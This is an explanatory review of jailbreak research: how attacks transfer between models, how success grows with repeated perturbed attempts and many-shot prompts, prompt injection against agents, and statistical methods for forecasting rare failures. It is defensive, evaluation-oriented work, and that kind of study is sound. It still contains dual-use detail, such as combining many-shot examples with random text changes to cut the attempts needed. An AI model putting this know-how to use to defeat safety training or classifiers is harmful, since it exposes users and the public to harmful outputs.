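Three papers report how often attacks developed on one model worked on fairly recent commercial models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) built its attacks on Qwen 2.5 14B, an open model from Alibaba. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) replayed, unchanged, the 40 most harmful attacks it had found on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. *CoFiBreak* (2026) trained an attacking model against Llama 3.1 8B and replayed the conversations that model produced.

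| Study | Attacks built on | Success on Claude | Success on OpenAI's models | Success on Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.5–24.2% | 29.5–36.3% | 36.2–47.5% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | gpt-oss-120B | 15–17.5% | 70–90% | 70% |
| *CoFiBreak*, one attempt | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 10.7% | 45.3% |

Claude had low transfer rates in all three studies, and Gemini had higher ones. Rates for OpenAI's models ranged from 10.7% for GPT-5-mini to 90% for GPT-4o mini, so these models resisted some transferred attacks but were very vulnerable to others. GPT-5 failed on 70% of the attacks built on gpt-oss-120B. Having the same developer might have contributed, but Gemini 3 Flash also failed on 70%. With only 40 attacks, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 55% to 82% for GPT-5 and about 9% to 32% for Claude Opus 4.7, but the difference between the two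 models is still clear.

A model that resists most single attempts can still fail often when an attacker gets several. Given ten attempts at each request, the *CoFiBreak* attacks broke Claude Opus 4.6 on 52.8% of requests. All of these targets are older than the best models of late 2026. Timm and colleagues tested some newer models and found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.

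Open models are generally easier targets. The attacks that Wu and colleagues built on Qwen succeeded between 24% and 68% of the time on other open models. *ECHO* (2026) allowed 25 prompts per request and reports success rates of 79% for attacks transferred from Gemma 3 12B to Qwen 2.5 7B and about 67% for those transferred between two sizes of Llama 2. Transfer evidently doesn't require a shared model family, and the weakness of the target may matter more.

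High transfer rates can also mislead, because a weak target fails under almost any attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran a separate attack search against each of several defences and then tried every set of prompts on every defence. Excluding a guard model that almost never failed, the prompts succeeded 71.7% of the time on the defence they were built for and 69.5% on the others. The two rates were close because the defences had not changed what the attacker was attacking, so the searches had nothing specific to adapt to. The choice of defence explained 66.7% of the variation in success, and the choice of search only 8.5%. A transfer rate is hard to interpret unless the researchers also report how often the target fails under unoptimised attacks.

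### From one generation to the next

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) reports such a baseline. Mitra ran an automated search for jailbreaks against four generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. For each generation, he kept the best attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm, then replayed that set of attacks on the other three generations.

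The attacks succeeded 12.3% to 33.7% of the time on the model generation they were built for and 1.4% to 7.9% of the time on the others. Those built on Gemma 3, the weakest generation, succeeded 33.7% of the time on Gemma 3 and 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, so at most about 7% of the attacks that worked on Gemma 3 can also have worked on Gemma 4. Plain harmful requests, with no attack, succeeded 4.6% of the time on Gemma 4. The two sets contain a different mix of requests, so the comparison is rough, but the replayed attacks apparently gave no advantage over plain requests.

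An earlier version of the paper reached nearly the opposite conclusion because it counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. By that measure, 44% to 46% of replayed attacks still worked on Gemma 3, though most of the answers were harmless. The corrected figures depend on a small judge model, and a larger one confirmed only 74% of the harmful labels it checked. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the gap between the two measures is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

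Although few attacks transferred between generations, newer models were not always safer. The success rate of fresh attacks rose from 19.0% on Gemma 2 to 33.7% on Gemma 3, then fell to 12.3% on Gemma 4. With three runs per model, Mitra does not claim statistical significance. The weak topics also changed. Success on cybercrime requests fell from 83% on Gemma 3 to 2% on Gemma 4, while success on misinformation requests fell only from 80% to 53%. A developer who replayed the old attacks on Gemma 4 would have seen almost no failures and missed the misinformation problem.

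A jailbreak can still work after a model is upgraded, though less often. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested one jailbreak on 179 harmful requests across many models. It worked on 99.4% of the requests against Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model, and on 20% against its successor, K3. With extended reasoning turned on, the rates fell to 23.5% for K2.5 and zero for K3.

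### AI agents and prompt injection

An AI agent uses tools, such as email or a payment system, to act for its user. The usual attack on an agent is prompt injection, in which the attacker gives it instructions that make it break its rules, either directly or by hiding them in a document the agent will read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models. They made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, and more than 60,000 succeeded.

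Many attacks that succeeded on one model also worked when the organisers replayed them on others. Models from the same developer tended to have similar weaknesses. One reusable attack made three Gemini models break their rules in 45% to 58% of the scenarios, and made Llama 3.3 70B and Cohere's Command-R do so in 33%. A selection of the best attacks also worked on two models that had not been in the competition.

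These attacks were the winners from a huge number of attempts, and most successful attacks were closely tailored to one model and one scenario. Some prizes also rewarded the number of breaks, which gave participants a reason to look for attacks that worked widely. The competition shows that attacks with broad reach exist and that a motivated crowd can find them, but it is weaker evidence about whether a typical failure would appear in other models.

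*APort Vault* (2026) found much less transfer when it replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models and counted only unauthorised payments as breaks. Only 83 attacks beat any model, and none beat more than five. Yet the failures were far from independent. Forty attacks beat more than one model, compared with about three expected if the 140 breaks had fallen at random across all 2,809 attacks. All 40 were conversations of several turns. The paper concludes that switching models would probably stop a known attack but provide no general protection.

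The two studies disagree partly because they count different things. Getting a model to break any rule in a scenario is easier than getting money out of an account. In *APort Vault*, the agents' payment requests carried over to other models far more readily than completed payments did.

The organisers of the competition also noticed that attacks which beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones. *PsychJail* (2026) supports this with a different method. Its attacking models transferred better when trained against the more robust Gemma 2 9B than when trained against easier targets. But optimising harder against a single model can make attacks transfer less well. Wu and colleagues made two versions of their attacks, and the version with the higher success rate on its original target generally transferred worse. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, that version succeeded 16.1% of the time, compared with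 25.5% for the other. A red team that finds a new failure on its most robust model should replay it on all its other models, but a high score on one weak model is weak evidence about the rest.

### Predicting the weaknesses of an untested model

Developers release models faster than anyone can test them fully, so it would help to estimate a new model's vulnerability from models that somebody has already tested. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, do this by placing models on a map. They send the same prompts to every model and convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The distance between models A and B is then

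distance(A, B) = √(average over prompts of ‖A's answer − B's answer‖²)

The method places models that give similar answers close together and predicts a new model's attack success rate from those of its neighbours. It can also combine this prediction with the new model's own results on the few prompts it has received.

Helm and colleagues repeatedly split 79 models at random into 50 with known success rates and 29 to predict, then compared their predictions with full results on 2,622 attacks. With ten prompts per model, the combined method was good at identifying the most vulnerable quarter of models. It scored 0.84, where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect method would score 1. Harmless prompts placed models on the map about as well as a typical category of harmful ones, so a tester could get a first impression of a model without asking it for anything dangerous.

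The map is most useful when testers can run very few tests. Compared with taking the success rate on the same prompts, the combined method reduced the average error by 5.2 percentage points with five prompts, 2.4 with ten and only 0.3 with 50, a number most red teams can afford to send.

With five prompts, even the best version was wrong by an average of 10.8 percentage points. That is accurate enough to distinguish a model that fails half the time from one that fails a tenth of the time, but not to tell whether a strong model fails on 1% of attacks or 0.1%. The random division also made the task easier than it would be in practice, because the 50 models with known results could include models from the same family or period as the one being predicted. A new generation with a different kind of safety training might have no close neighbours on the map. The map also predicts an average over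 a fixed set of attacks, so it cannot reveal a universal jailbreak outside that set.

It is possible to predict which attacks will transfer between closely related models. *One Leak Away* (2025) used the internal activations of Llama 2 7B Chat to predict which jailbreaks would work on an unseen model fine-tuned from it, and its predictions were right about 75% of the time. This is useful for a company that builds on an open model, but it requires access to the original model's internals.

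### Bare models and full systems

In most of these experiments, researchers attacked either a bare model or a commercial one through a programming interface, where the provider may run filters that outsiders cannot see. Wu and colleagues note that Claude's low transfer rates could come from such filters, from the model's training or from its size, and their data cannot separate these causes. A company that copied only the model's training might therefore not get the same protection.

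Against a system with classifiers, an attack has to get past every layer:

P(system fails) = P(attack passes the classifiers) × P(model complies, given that it passed)

If a replayed attack works on 70% of requests to the bare model and the classifiers miss 5% of those attempts, the full system fails 3.5% of the time. An attacker who practised on an open model has not been able to adapt to the classifiers, so transfer to the full system should usually be lower than transfer to the bare model. Angell and colleagues argue for external classifiers partly because imitating a model's harmless answers does not reproduce a separate system that checks them.

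Classifiers can also create shared weaknesses. If a company puts the same classifier in front of five products, an attack that gets past it on one product also gets past it on the other four, even if the products use different models.

Changing only the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer writes for a product, can also affect how often attacks succeed. When Helm and colleagues tested Gemma 3 4B with 100 different system prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ more in vulnerability than two models from rival companies. A red team that wants its findings to be useful elsewhere should record the system prompt and active safeguards, and also test the model without them when it can.

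## How fast does risk grow with more attempts and longer prompts?

A red team might try each harmful request a hundred times, but an attacker with a simple script can try one ten thousand times. An attacker can also use much longer prompts than most tests do. Both can make an attack more likely to succeed, and researchers have fitted curves to both to forecast the results of larger tests from smaller ones. Forecasts for longer prompts deserve less trust because that curve is an observed pattern with only a tentative explanation, while the curve for repeated attempts follows mostly from arithmetic.

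### Ten thousand attempts at each request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurements in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. They put 159 requests from HarmBench to several commercial models up to 10,000 times each, making small random changes to the text every time, such as capitalizing letters. A request counted as broken once any attempt succeeded. The researchers read every answer that their automated judge flagged.

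Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of requests when asked each one once, without changes. That rose to 41% with 100 altered attempts per request and 78% with 10,000. At 10,000 attempts, GPT-4o reached 89% and Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 50%. A run of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost about $9 and produced harmful answers to half of the requests.

Growth was fast at first and then slowed. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 attempts broke 41% of the requests and the next 9,900 broke only another 37%. Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula described most of their curves:

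−log(ASR@N) = a · N^(−b)

Here a and b are constants fitted to each model. This formula is a power law, meaning that one quantity varies as a fixed power of another, and it plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Using only the first 1,000 attempts, the researchers predicted success rates at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and sound, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models that ended with high success rates.

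The attack seems to succeed more by luck than by finding reliable weaknesses. When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful text again, it worked only about 30% of the time. The random changes still helped. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 500 altered attempts succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times as many as 500 repetitions of the original text.

All of these models date from 2024, so the percentages have little bearing on current products. The shape of the curve may still hold, though a strong defence could change it. In a LessWrong post about the work, also called *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, the researchers wrote that they expected classifiers on inputs and outputs to change the slope significantly.

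### Why unequal requests produce a power law

The formula is surprising because repeated attempts at a single request should follow a different one. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. At p = 1%, that chance is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined the same data request by request and found this exponential fall. The power law appeared only when they averaged over the requests. It arises because the model is much harder to jailbreak on some requests than on others.

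Suppose half of all requests have a 10% chance of success per attempt, a quarter have a 1% chance, an eighth have a 0.1% chance, and so on. The table compares this mixture with a single request that has a 1% chance per attempt.

| Attempts per request | Chance that the single request is unbroken | Share of the mixture unbroken |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 65% |
| 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 16% |
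| 10,000 | practically 0 | 8% |

After N attempts, nearly all requests with a per-attempt chance of breaking well above 1/N have broken, and almost none with a chance well below 1/N have. The unbroken share is therefore close to the share of requests whose chance is below 1/N. In this mixture, that share halves each time N grows tenfold, so it follows a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the long-run curve depends only on the hardest requests. Under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b if and only if the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). This explains an exception that Hughes and colleagues had noticed, in which the success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every request succeeded within the permitted number of attempts, so the test set contained no very hard requests to slow the curve.

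The inequality between requests is visible in newer models too. In the *CoFiBreak* experiments, one attempt broke 13.2% of requests to Claude and ten attempts broke 52.8%. Ten would have broken about 76% if every request had the same chance of breaking and the attempts were independent. Some of the inequality comes from the requests themselves. When Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many attempts each took to break, the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8.

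### Deriving the curve from a Beta distribution

To turn this explanation into a forecast, a tester needs a formula for how the chances vary. Feng and colleagues, whose three-part description of a test appeared earlier, assume that they follow a Beta distribution. This is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with two parameters, α and β. The density of requests with chance p is proportional to

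p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1)

Multiplying this density by (1 − p)^N just replaces β with β + N, so the average unbroken share over all requests has an exact solution:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) / B(α, β)

B is the Beta function, the constant that makes each density add up to 1. For large N, the ratio simplifies to

1 − ASR@N ≈ c · N^(−α)

where c depends on α and β but not on N. For the values that Feng and colleagues usually found, with α below 1 and β below 2, this approximation is accurate to within about 1% from 20 attempts onwards.

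The exponent α measures how scarce the very hard requests are. If α is small, many requests have a tiny chance of success, and the unbroken share falls slowly. At α = 0.3 it halves with every tenfold increase in attempts, while at α = 1 it falls by nine-tenths. (Feng and colleagues remark in one passage that a small α means fast growth, but their own formula implies the opposite.)

When the attack success rate (ASR) is high, this law is nearly the same as the one Hughes and colleagues fitted, because −log(ASR) is close to 1 − ASR. The two laws differ when the ASR is low, so a tester should check which one a published exponent comes from.

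### Forecasting 10,000 attempts from 100

The method that Feng and colleagues built on this law is called SABER. The tester makes n attempts at each request, counts the successes for each one, and finds the values of α and β that make those counts most likely. The forecast then takes the measured success rate at n attempts and extends it:

ASR@N = 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

Suppose a red team has broken 40% of its requests with 100 attempts at each, and the fitted α is 0.3. For 10,000 attempts, n/N is 0.01, and 0.01^0.3 is about 0.25. Multiplying the 60% of requests still unbroken by 0.25 gives about 15%, so the forecast is that about 85% of requests will break.

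That figure depends heavily on α. With the same 40% starting point, α = 0.2 gives 76% and α = 0.4 gives 90%. A tester can also solve the formula for the number of attempts an attacker would need. At α = 0.3, breaking 95% of the requests would take about 400,000 attempts per request. An attacker with free access to an open model might manage that easily, but it would be hard to hide from a provider that monitors its users.

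Feng and colleagues tested SABER on all 12 combinations of three attack methods, two target models and two judges. Using 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, it predicted ASR@1000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method.

The baseline puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N to predict the risk over N attempts. This method fails because it treats any request with no observed successes as unbreakable. A request with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has about a 61% chance of never succeeding in 100 attempts, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000. SABER avoids this error by using the success counts from all requests to estimate how many such requests there are.

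The average error makes both methods look somewhat better than they are, because the true ASR@1000 was above 97% in six of the 12 combinations, which left little room to be wrong. In the other six, the average error was about 2.5 points for SABER and about 17 for the baseline. SABER's largest error was 6 points. Its forecasts are still good, but they extend the data only tenfold, while going from 100 to 10,000 attempts extends the data a hundredfold.

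More data improved the forecasts, with diminishing returns. Increasing the attempts per request from 50 to 200 reduced SABER's error at N = 1,000 from 2.3 to 1.3 points. Cutting the requests from 159 to 80 raised the error only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting them to 40 raised it to 2.9. In a simulation with 159 requests, 10 attempts at each gave much better estimates of α and β than 5, and 50 did almost as well as 1,000. The error also grew when some requests received many more attempts than others.

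A red team that keeps only the attack that works best on one attempt may discard one that works better over many attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, ADV-LLM, which uses a trained model to write suffixes, beat random text changes on the first attempt. Random changes had overtaken it by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and different. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that if neither the attack nor the target has any randomness, N attempts just repeat the same one. It recommends counting the different answers to each request and dividing by N. If the result is close to 1, the model has at least given a new answer nearly every time.

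Judging errors also accumulate with more attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless answers has about a 90% chance of flagging at least one of 100 such answers. Randomness in a judge's verdicts adds to the problem. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) found that success rates fell by 12 to 24 points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row.

### Does the exponent stay fixed?

In September 2026, Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, challenged the power law. He borrowed a model from the physics of glass, in which a particle sits in a trap and escapes only if a random jolt carries it over a barrier. A harmful answer corresponds to an escape. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

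p = e^(−A − h/T)

with a maximum of 1. A is a barrier that belongs to the request, h is a further barrier that depends on the particular random change to the text, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. Across requests, A follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The h barriers follow an exponential distribution whose average size differs between requests. Five numbers describe the whole system for a given model.

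In Biroli's model, the logarithm of each request's average chance, p, roughly follows a bell curve, so the chances are roughly log-normal. Their density near zero shrinks faster than any power of p, so extremely hard requests are rarer, and the unbroken share falls faster as N grows, than a Beta distribution implies. The exponent of this decline keeps rising roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

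Biroli tested five open models with between 3 billion and 9 billion parameters on up to 400 AdvBench requests. For the longest runs, he made 10,000 random changes to each request. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the measured exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at a few hundred, without levelling off. Under the Beta model, the exponent would also rise somewhat, because it approaches α only once N is well above β, but it should then level off.

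His forecasts are stronger evidence because they compare the two models directly. He fitted each one to results from up to 100 attempts and predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000. His own model was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while the Beta model was off by a factor of about 1.7 on Qwen 2.5 3B and nearly 2 on Qwen 2.5 7B. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the two were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by then fewer than one request in 1,000 was still unbroken. A developer who only wants to know whether most requests will break could use either model there.

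When people checked a sample of verdicts from Biroli's judge blind, they agreed with only 14% of its "harmful" flags. But he repeated the analysis with a second judge, whose flags people agreed with 79% of the time, and his model still forecast better than the Beta model. It also did better on requests that weren't used to fit the models.

Most of his experiments added random noise to the AI model's internal representation of the prompt, which an outside attacker cannot do. He checked that the structure of his own model also held for random changes to the text. But he did not test any commercial models, and his framework does not cover attacks that improve through feedback.

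Other results also suggest that fixed exponents make forecasts too low. Hughes and colleagues underestimated the final rates of the models that broke most often, and SABER's forecasts were too low in nine of its 12 combinations and too high in only two. A rising exponent would produce both patterns, though neither proves that Biroli's distribution is right. If the exponent in the example above averaged 0.5 instead of 0.3 between 100 and 10,000 attempts, the forecast would be 94% rather than 85%.

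The Beta model is still a reasonable choice for extrapolating about tenfold, since it is simple and Feng and colleagues tested it with realistic text attacks. For a hundredfold extrapolation, a tester would do better to fit both models and report the range. Both models could overestimate the risk if a safeguard blocks every version of some requests, because neither distribution allows for a success chance of exactly zero. In that case, the actual risk curve would level off below 100%.

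#### A crossover to exponential growth

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, had already reported a different departure from the power law. Without an adversarial suffix, the unbroken share fell as a power of N. With a suffix on a weak model, Llama 3.2 3B, it fell much faster:

unbroken share ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The last factor eventually dominates and makes the fall exponential. Halder and colleagues attribute the exponential fall to a minimum chance of success. If the suffix is strong enough that even the safest request has, for example, a 1% chance of breaking on each attempt, repeated attempts will soon break every request. On a stronger GPT model, the power law persisted even with the suffix.

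Biroli argues that such a crossover can come from the test set alone. Any finite set has a hardest request, and once all the others have broken, the curve depends only on that one. The curve for a single request is always exponential. To support this, he drew random subsets of his 400 requests. Each subset followed the general curve until its own hardest request dominated, and larger subsets departed from the curve later.

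Biroli's argument is convincing for his own data, and the arithmetic applies to every finite benchmark. But he did not test suffixes, so Halder and colleagues may still be right about them, since a strong suffix could give every request a minimum chance of success. If adding requests to the test set moves the crossover to larger N, the test set caused it, and if the crossover doesn't move, the minimum is probably real. Until that is checked, a tester who sees the curve turn exponential should suspect that the test set has run out of hard requests, which real attackers may still ask. How risk grows with the number of different queries is a separate problem with its own statistics.

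### Adding examples to the prompt

Attackers can also put more pressure on a model by making a single prompt longer. In many-shot jailbreaking, the prompt contains a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with requests it should refuse, followed by the attacker's real request. The attack exploits in-context learning, a model's ordinary ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Many-shot jailbreaking became practical around 2023, when developers increased the amount of text a model could read at once from a long essay to several novels.

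*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) reports that on several tasks the attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with five examples but worked consistently with 256. On requests about subjects such as violence and deception, harmful answers were still becoming more frequent at prompt lengths of nearly 70,000 tokens. On yes-or-no personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B all give the undesirable answers.

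The examples did not have to match the subject of the final request. For requests about deception, examples from many other categories worked about as well as examples of deception, but examples from only the discrimination category failed.

To find a law, Anil and colleagues measured something more sensitive than the success rate. They took a particular harmful answer, calculated the probability that the model would give it, and averaged the negative logarithm of that probability over many requests. A lower value means a more effective attack. With n examples in the prompt, it followed

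average of −log P(harmful answer) = C · n^(−γ) + K

C sets the starting level, γ sets how quickly examples take effect, and K is the limit the curve approaches as the number of examples grows. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where C sets the intercept and γ sets the slope.

This measure can detect changes that sampling would miss. If −log P falls from 30 to 20, the answer becomes about 22,000 times more likely, but its probability is still only about two in a billion. A red team that only counted harmful answers would find none before or after the change.

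Within the Claude 2.0 family, larger models were more vulnerable than smaller ones. They learned faster from examples, so they had larger values of γ and tended to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. This comparison covers only one family from 2023, but it is a reason not to assume that a test on a small model gives a safe upper limit on the risk for a larger one.

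### Why safety training moved the intercept more than the slope

Anil and colleagues tracked the curve during supervised training, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives rewards for them. Both methods raised the intercept, making harmful answers less likely at every prompt length, but did not reduce the slope. They found much the same when they trained a model specifically to respond well to many-shot attacks with up to ten examples and then tested it on attacks with up to 30.

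A higher intercept delays the attack without stopping it. If K is zero, the number of examples needed to bring −log P down to some level L is

n = (C/L)^(1/γ)

If γ is 0.2 and training raises C by half, an attacker needs about 7.6 times as many examples (1.5^5), so an attack that used to take 100 would take about 760. That many might not fit in the longest prompt a product accepts, and the defence would then work for as long as the limit stayed in place. But Anil and colleagues found that combining the attack with another jailbreak can lower the curve again, so the attacker needs far fewer examples. If training brought γ down to zero, extra examples would not help the attacker at any prompt length.

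The slope may have changed so little because the attack relies on a general ability to learn from examples in the prompt. Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions, and they suggest that the same mechanism produces both. On this account, safety training lowers the initial probability of a harmful answer, but each example still raises it at the usual rate. It could be difficult to reduce that rate for harmful patterns without also reducing it for useful ones. The evidence for a shared mechanism is indirect, since two processes can follow curves of the same shape for different reasons.

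Changing the prompt worked better than training in one test. Anil and colleagues placed warnings about jailbreaks before and after a prompt with 205 examples, and the attack's success rate on requests about deception fell from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals reduced it only to 54%. The researchers did not measure how much the warnings would interfere with legitimate use.

### Later replications and repairs

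Ackerman and Panickssery's *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) replicated the power law on Llama 3.1 8B but reached a different conclusion about training. They trained the model on about 4,000 examples, some of them many-shot attacks followed by proper refusals and the rest ordinary conversations. After this training, the slope was much flatter, and on some sets of requests it disappeared.

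On one set of harmful requests, the original model gave inappropriate answers about 45% of the time when prompts contained 48 examples, compared with 2% for the trained model. In a test of whether the model would insult its user, the rate fell from about 96% to between 0% and 3%, depending on the judge. The trained model still learned a harmless pattern from examples as well as the original did, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

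Ackerman and Panickssery think they succeeded because of the variety of attacks in their training data. Chat models use special markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. A provider can strip these markers from user input, but an attacker can invent substitutes. The training data included many such substitutes, and training without them did not generalise. The small model may also have been protected partly because it had trouble understanding unfamiliar markers, which a larger model might understand.

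Ackerman and Panickssery also used short prompts, with a maximum of 8,192 tokens. They projected that on one set of requests the trained model would start to fail at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this longer than the model could handle, but other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on prompts four times as long. Ackerman and Panickssery's work shows that training can change the slope over a limited range, but not whether the change lasts at the prompt lengths attackers would use.

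*What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) directly measured the success rate of attacks with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, using 50 clearly harmful requests on Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. With an opening instruction that encouraged misbehaviour, the rate peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. With a neutral instruction, the attacks mostly failed until the final rise.

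The length of the prompt mattered more than the number of examples or their subject. On the Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones. That doesn't fit easily with the idea that the model learns to be harmful by imitation. Kim and colleagues suggest that very long prompts make safety behaviour inconsistent in general. If so, training a model to resist harmful examples might not protect it against long prompts filled with other text.

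These results don't flatly contradict those of Anil and colleagues, who measured the probability of chosen answers and used different examples, written by a model without safety training. The −log P of a chosen answer can fall smoothly while the success rate changes unevenly, because that answer is only one of the many ways the model can comply or refuse.

### What short prompts can forecast

A tester with access to a model's probabilities can choose a harmful answer, measure its −log P with, say, 4 and 16 examples in the prompt, and extrapolate. If −log P falls from 40 to 30, each fourfold increase in examples cuts it by a quarter, so it should be about 17 at 256 examples if the trend continues. This forecasts how fast the attack is gaining strength but not its success rate, since other harmful answers may be much more likely than the one the tester chose.

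The forecast also assumes that K is close to zero, which we can't confirm from short prompts. If K is large, the curve will flatten later and the risk will be lower than predicted. Many commercial models don't provide the probabilities, which is why Anil and colleagues had to leave Google's models out of their comparison.

Success rates from short prompts are an even weaker guide to risk. A tester who measured the models that Kim and colleagues used at 1,000 tokens, and again at a length where the success rate had fallen, would conclude that longer prompts were safer and miss the rise near the maximum length. Testers can avoid this mistake by running at least some tests at the longest prompt length the product accepts. A developer can also lower that limit, but this makes the product less useful to people who need long documents.

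Combining long prompts with repeated attempts can be much more effective than either method alone. Hughes and colleagues put 100 many-shot examples in front of each request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples broke only 6.3% of the requests when the requests were not randomly changed. When each attempt also made random changes, adding the examples cut the number of attempts needed to break 74% of the requests from about 6,000 to 274. The long prompt raised the chance of success on each attempt, so a SABER forecast fitted to short prompts would have badly underestimated the combined attack.

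## Can a small test set forecast the worst query in deployment?

A deployed model receives more attempts at each request than a red team makes, and far more distinct queries. A query here is the exact text someone sends, so a thousand people asking for the same thing in their own words send a thousand queries. If one query in 100,000 reliably gets past a model's safeguards, a test set of 1,000 has a 99% chance of containing none of these queries, while a product that handles ten million queries a day will receive about 100 of them daily.

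*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) proposed a way to forecast such failures from a test in which nothing failed. The method uses each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single attempt at the query produces the harmful behavior. These probabilities can differ enormously between queries even when one attempt at each gets only refusals. The highest ones in a small test give some idea of the worst query in a much larger set.

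### From near misses to a forecast

The tester first estimates the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set. If the behaviour is one particular answer and the tester can read the model's token probabilities, a single pass through the model gives p. Otherwise the tester samples many answers to each query and counts the harmful ones.

The second step converts each probability into an elicitation score:

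ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher p always gives a higher score. Scores have no upper limit, so a line through them can rise forever without forecasting a probability above 1.

The tester then takes the ten highest scores and estimates what share of all queries would score at least as high. In a test set of 1,000, the top score represents roughly one query in 1,000, the second two in 1,000, and so on. Ordinary least squares fits a straight line to these ten points:

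log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer. In a deployment of n queries, the worst should be about as rare as one in n, so the last step solves the line for the score at that rarity:

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Converting back gives the forecast probability, p(n) = e^(−e^(−ψ(n))). −log p(n) therefore follows a power law, shrinking by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold.

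Suppose the top 1% of test queries reach p = 0.001 and the top 0.1% reach p = 0.01. Two points are enough to draw the line:

| One query in | Elicitation probability p | −log p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.001 | 6.91 | −1.93 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01 | 4.61 | −1.53 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.046 | 3.07 | −1.12 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.13 | 2.05 | −0.72 |

Each tenfold increase in query rarity cuts −log p by a third. The top 0.001% of queries should therefore produce the harmful answer about 13% of the time, although no query in the test did so more than about 1% of the time. Multiplying p by ten at each step would have given 100% instead of 13%.

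### Why the points might lie on a line

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of that maximum approaches one of three families as the number of draws grows. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, for which the chance of exceeding x is

S(x) = 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x−μ)/β)

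Here μ sets the location of the distribution and β sets its spread. When x is large, ε is tiny and 1 − e^(−ε) nearly equals ε, so log S(x) is close to (μ − x)/β, which is linear in x. Jones and colleagues therefore call their procedure the Gumbel-tail method.

The theory doesn't establish that elicitation scores belong to the Gumbel family rather than one of the other two. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel family by analogy with the training of language models, where the logarithm of the model's error falls linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They suggest that searching through more queries is also a kind of optimisation, so its best result might improve in the same way. The analogy is a reason to try the line, but it doesn't prove that the scores are Gumbel.

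Even if the distribution belongs to the Gumbel family, the line may not stay straight. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) point out in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the maximum of draws from a bell curve also approaches a Gumbel distribution, yet the logarithm of the bell curve's tail keeps bending. A straight line is a sensible approximation over a short distance, but only experiments can show how far it holds.

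### Three measures of deployment risk

The same line produces forecasts of three quantities. For n deployment queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, they are

worst-query risk = max(p₁, …, pₙ)

behaviour frequency = share of queries with p > τ

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Worst-query risk describes the most effective query that anyone sends, and its forecast is p(n).

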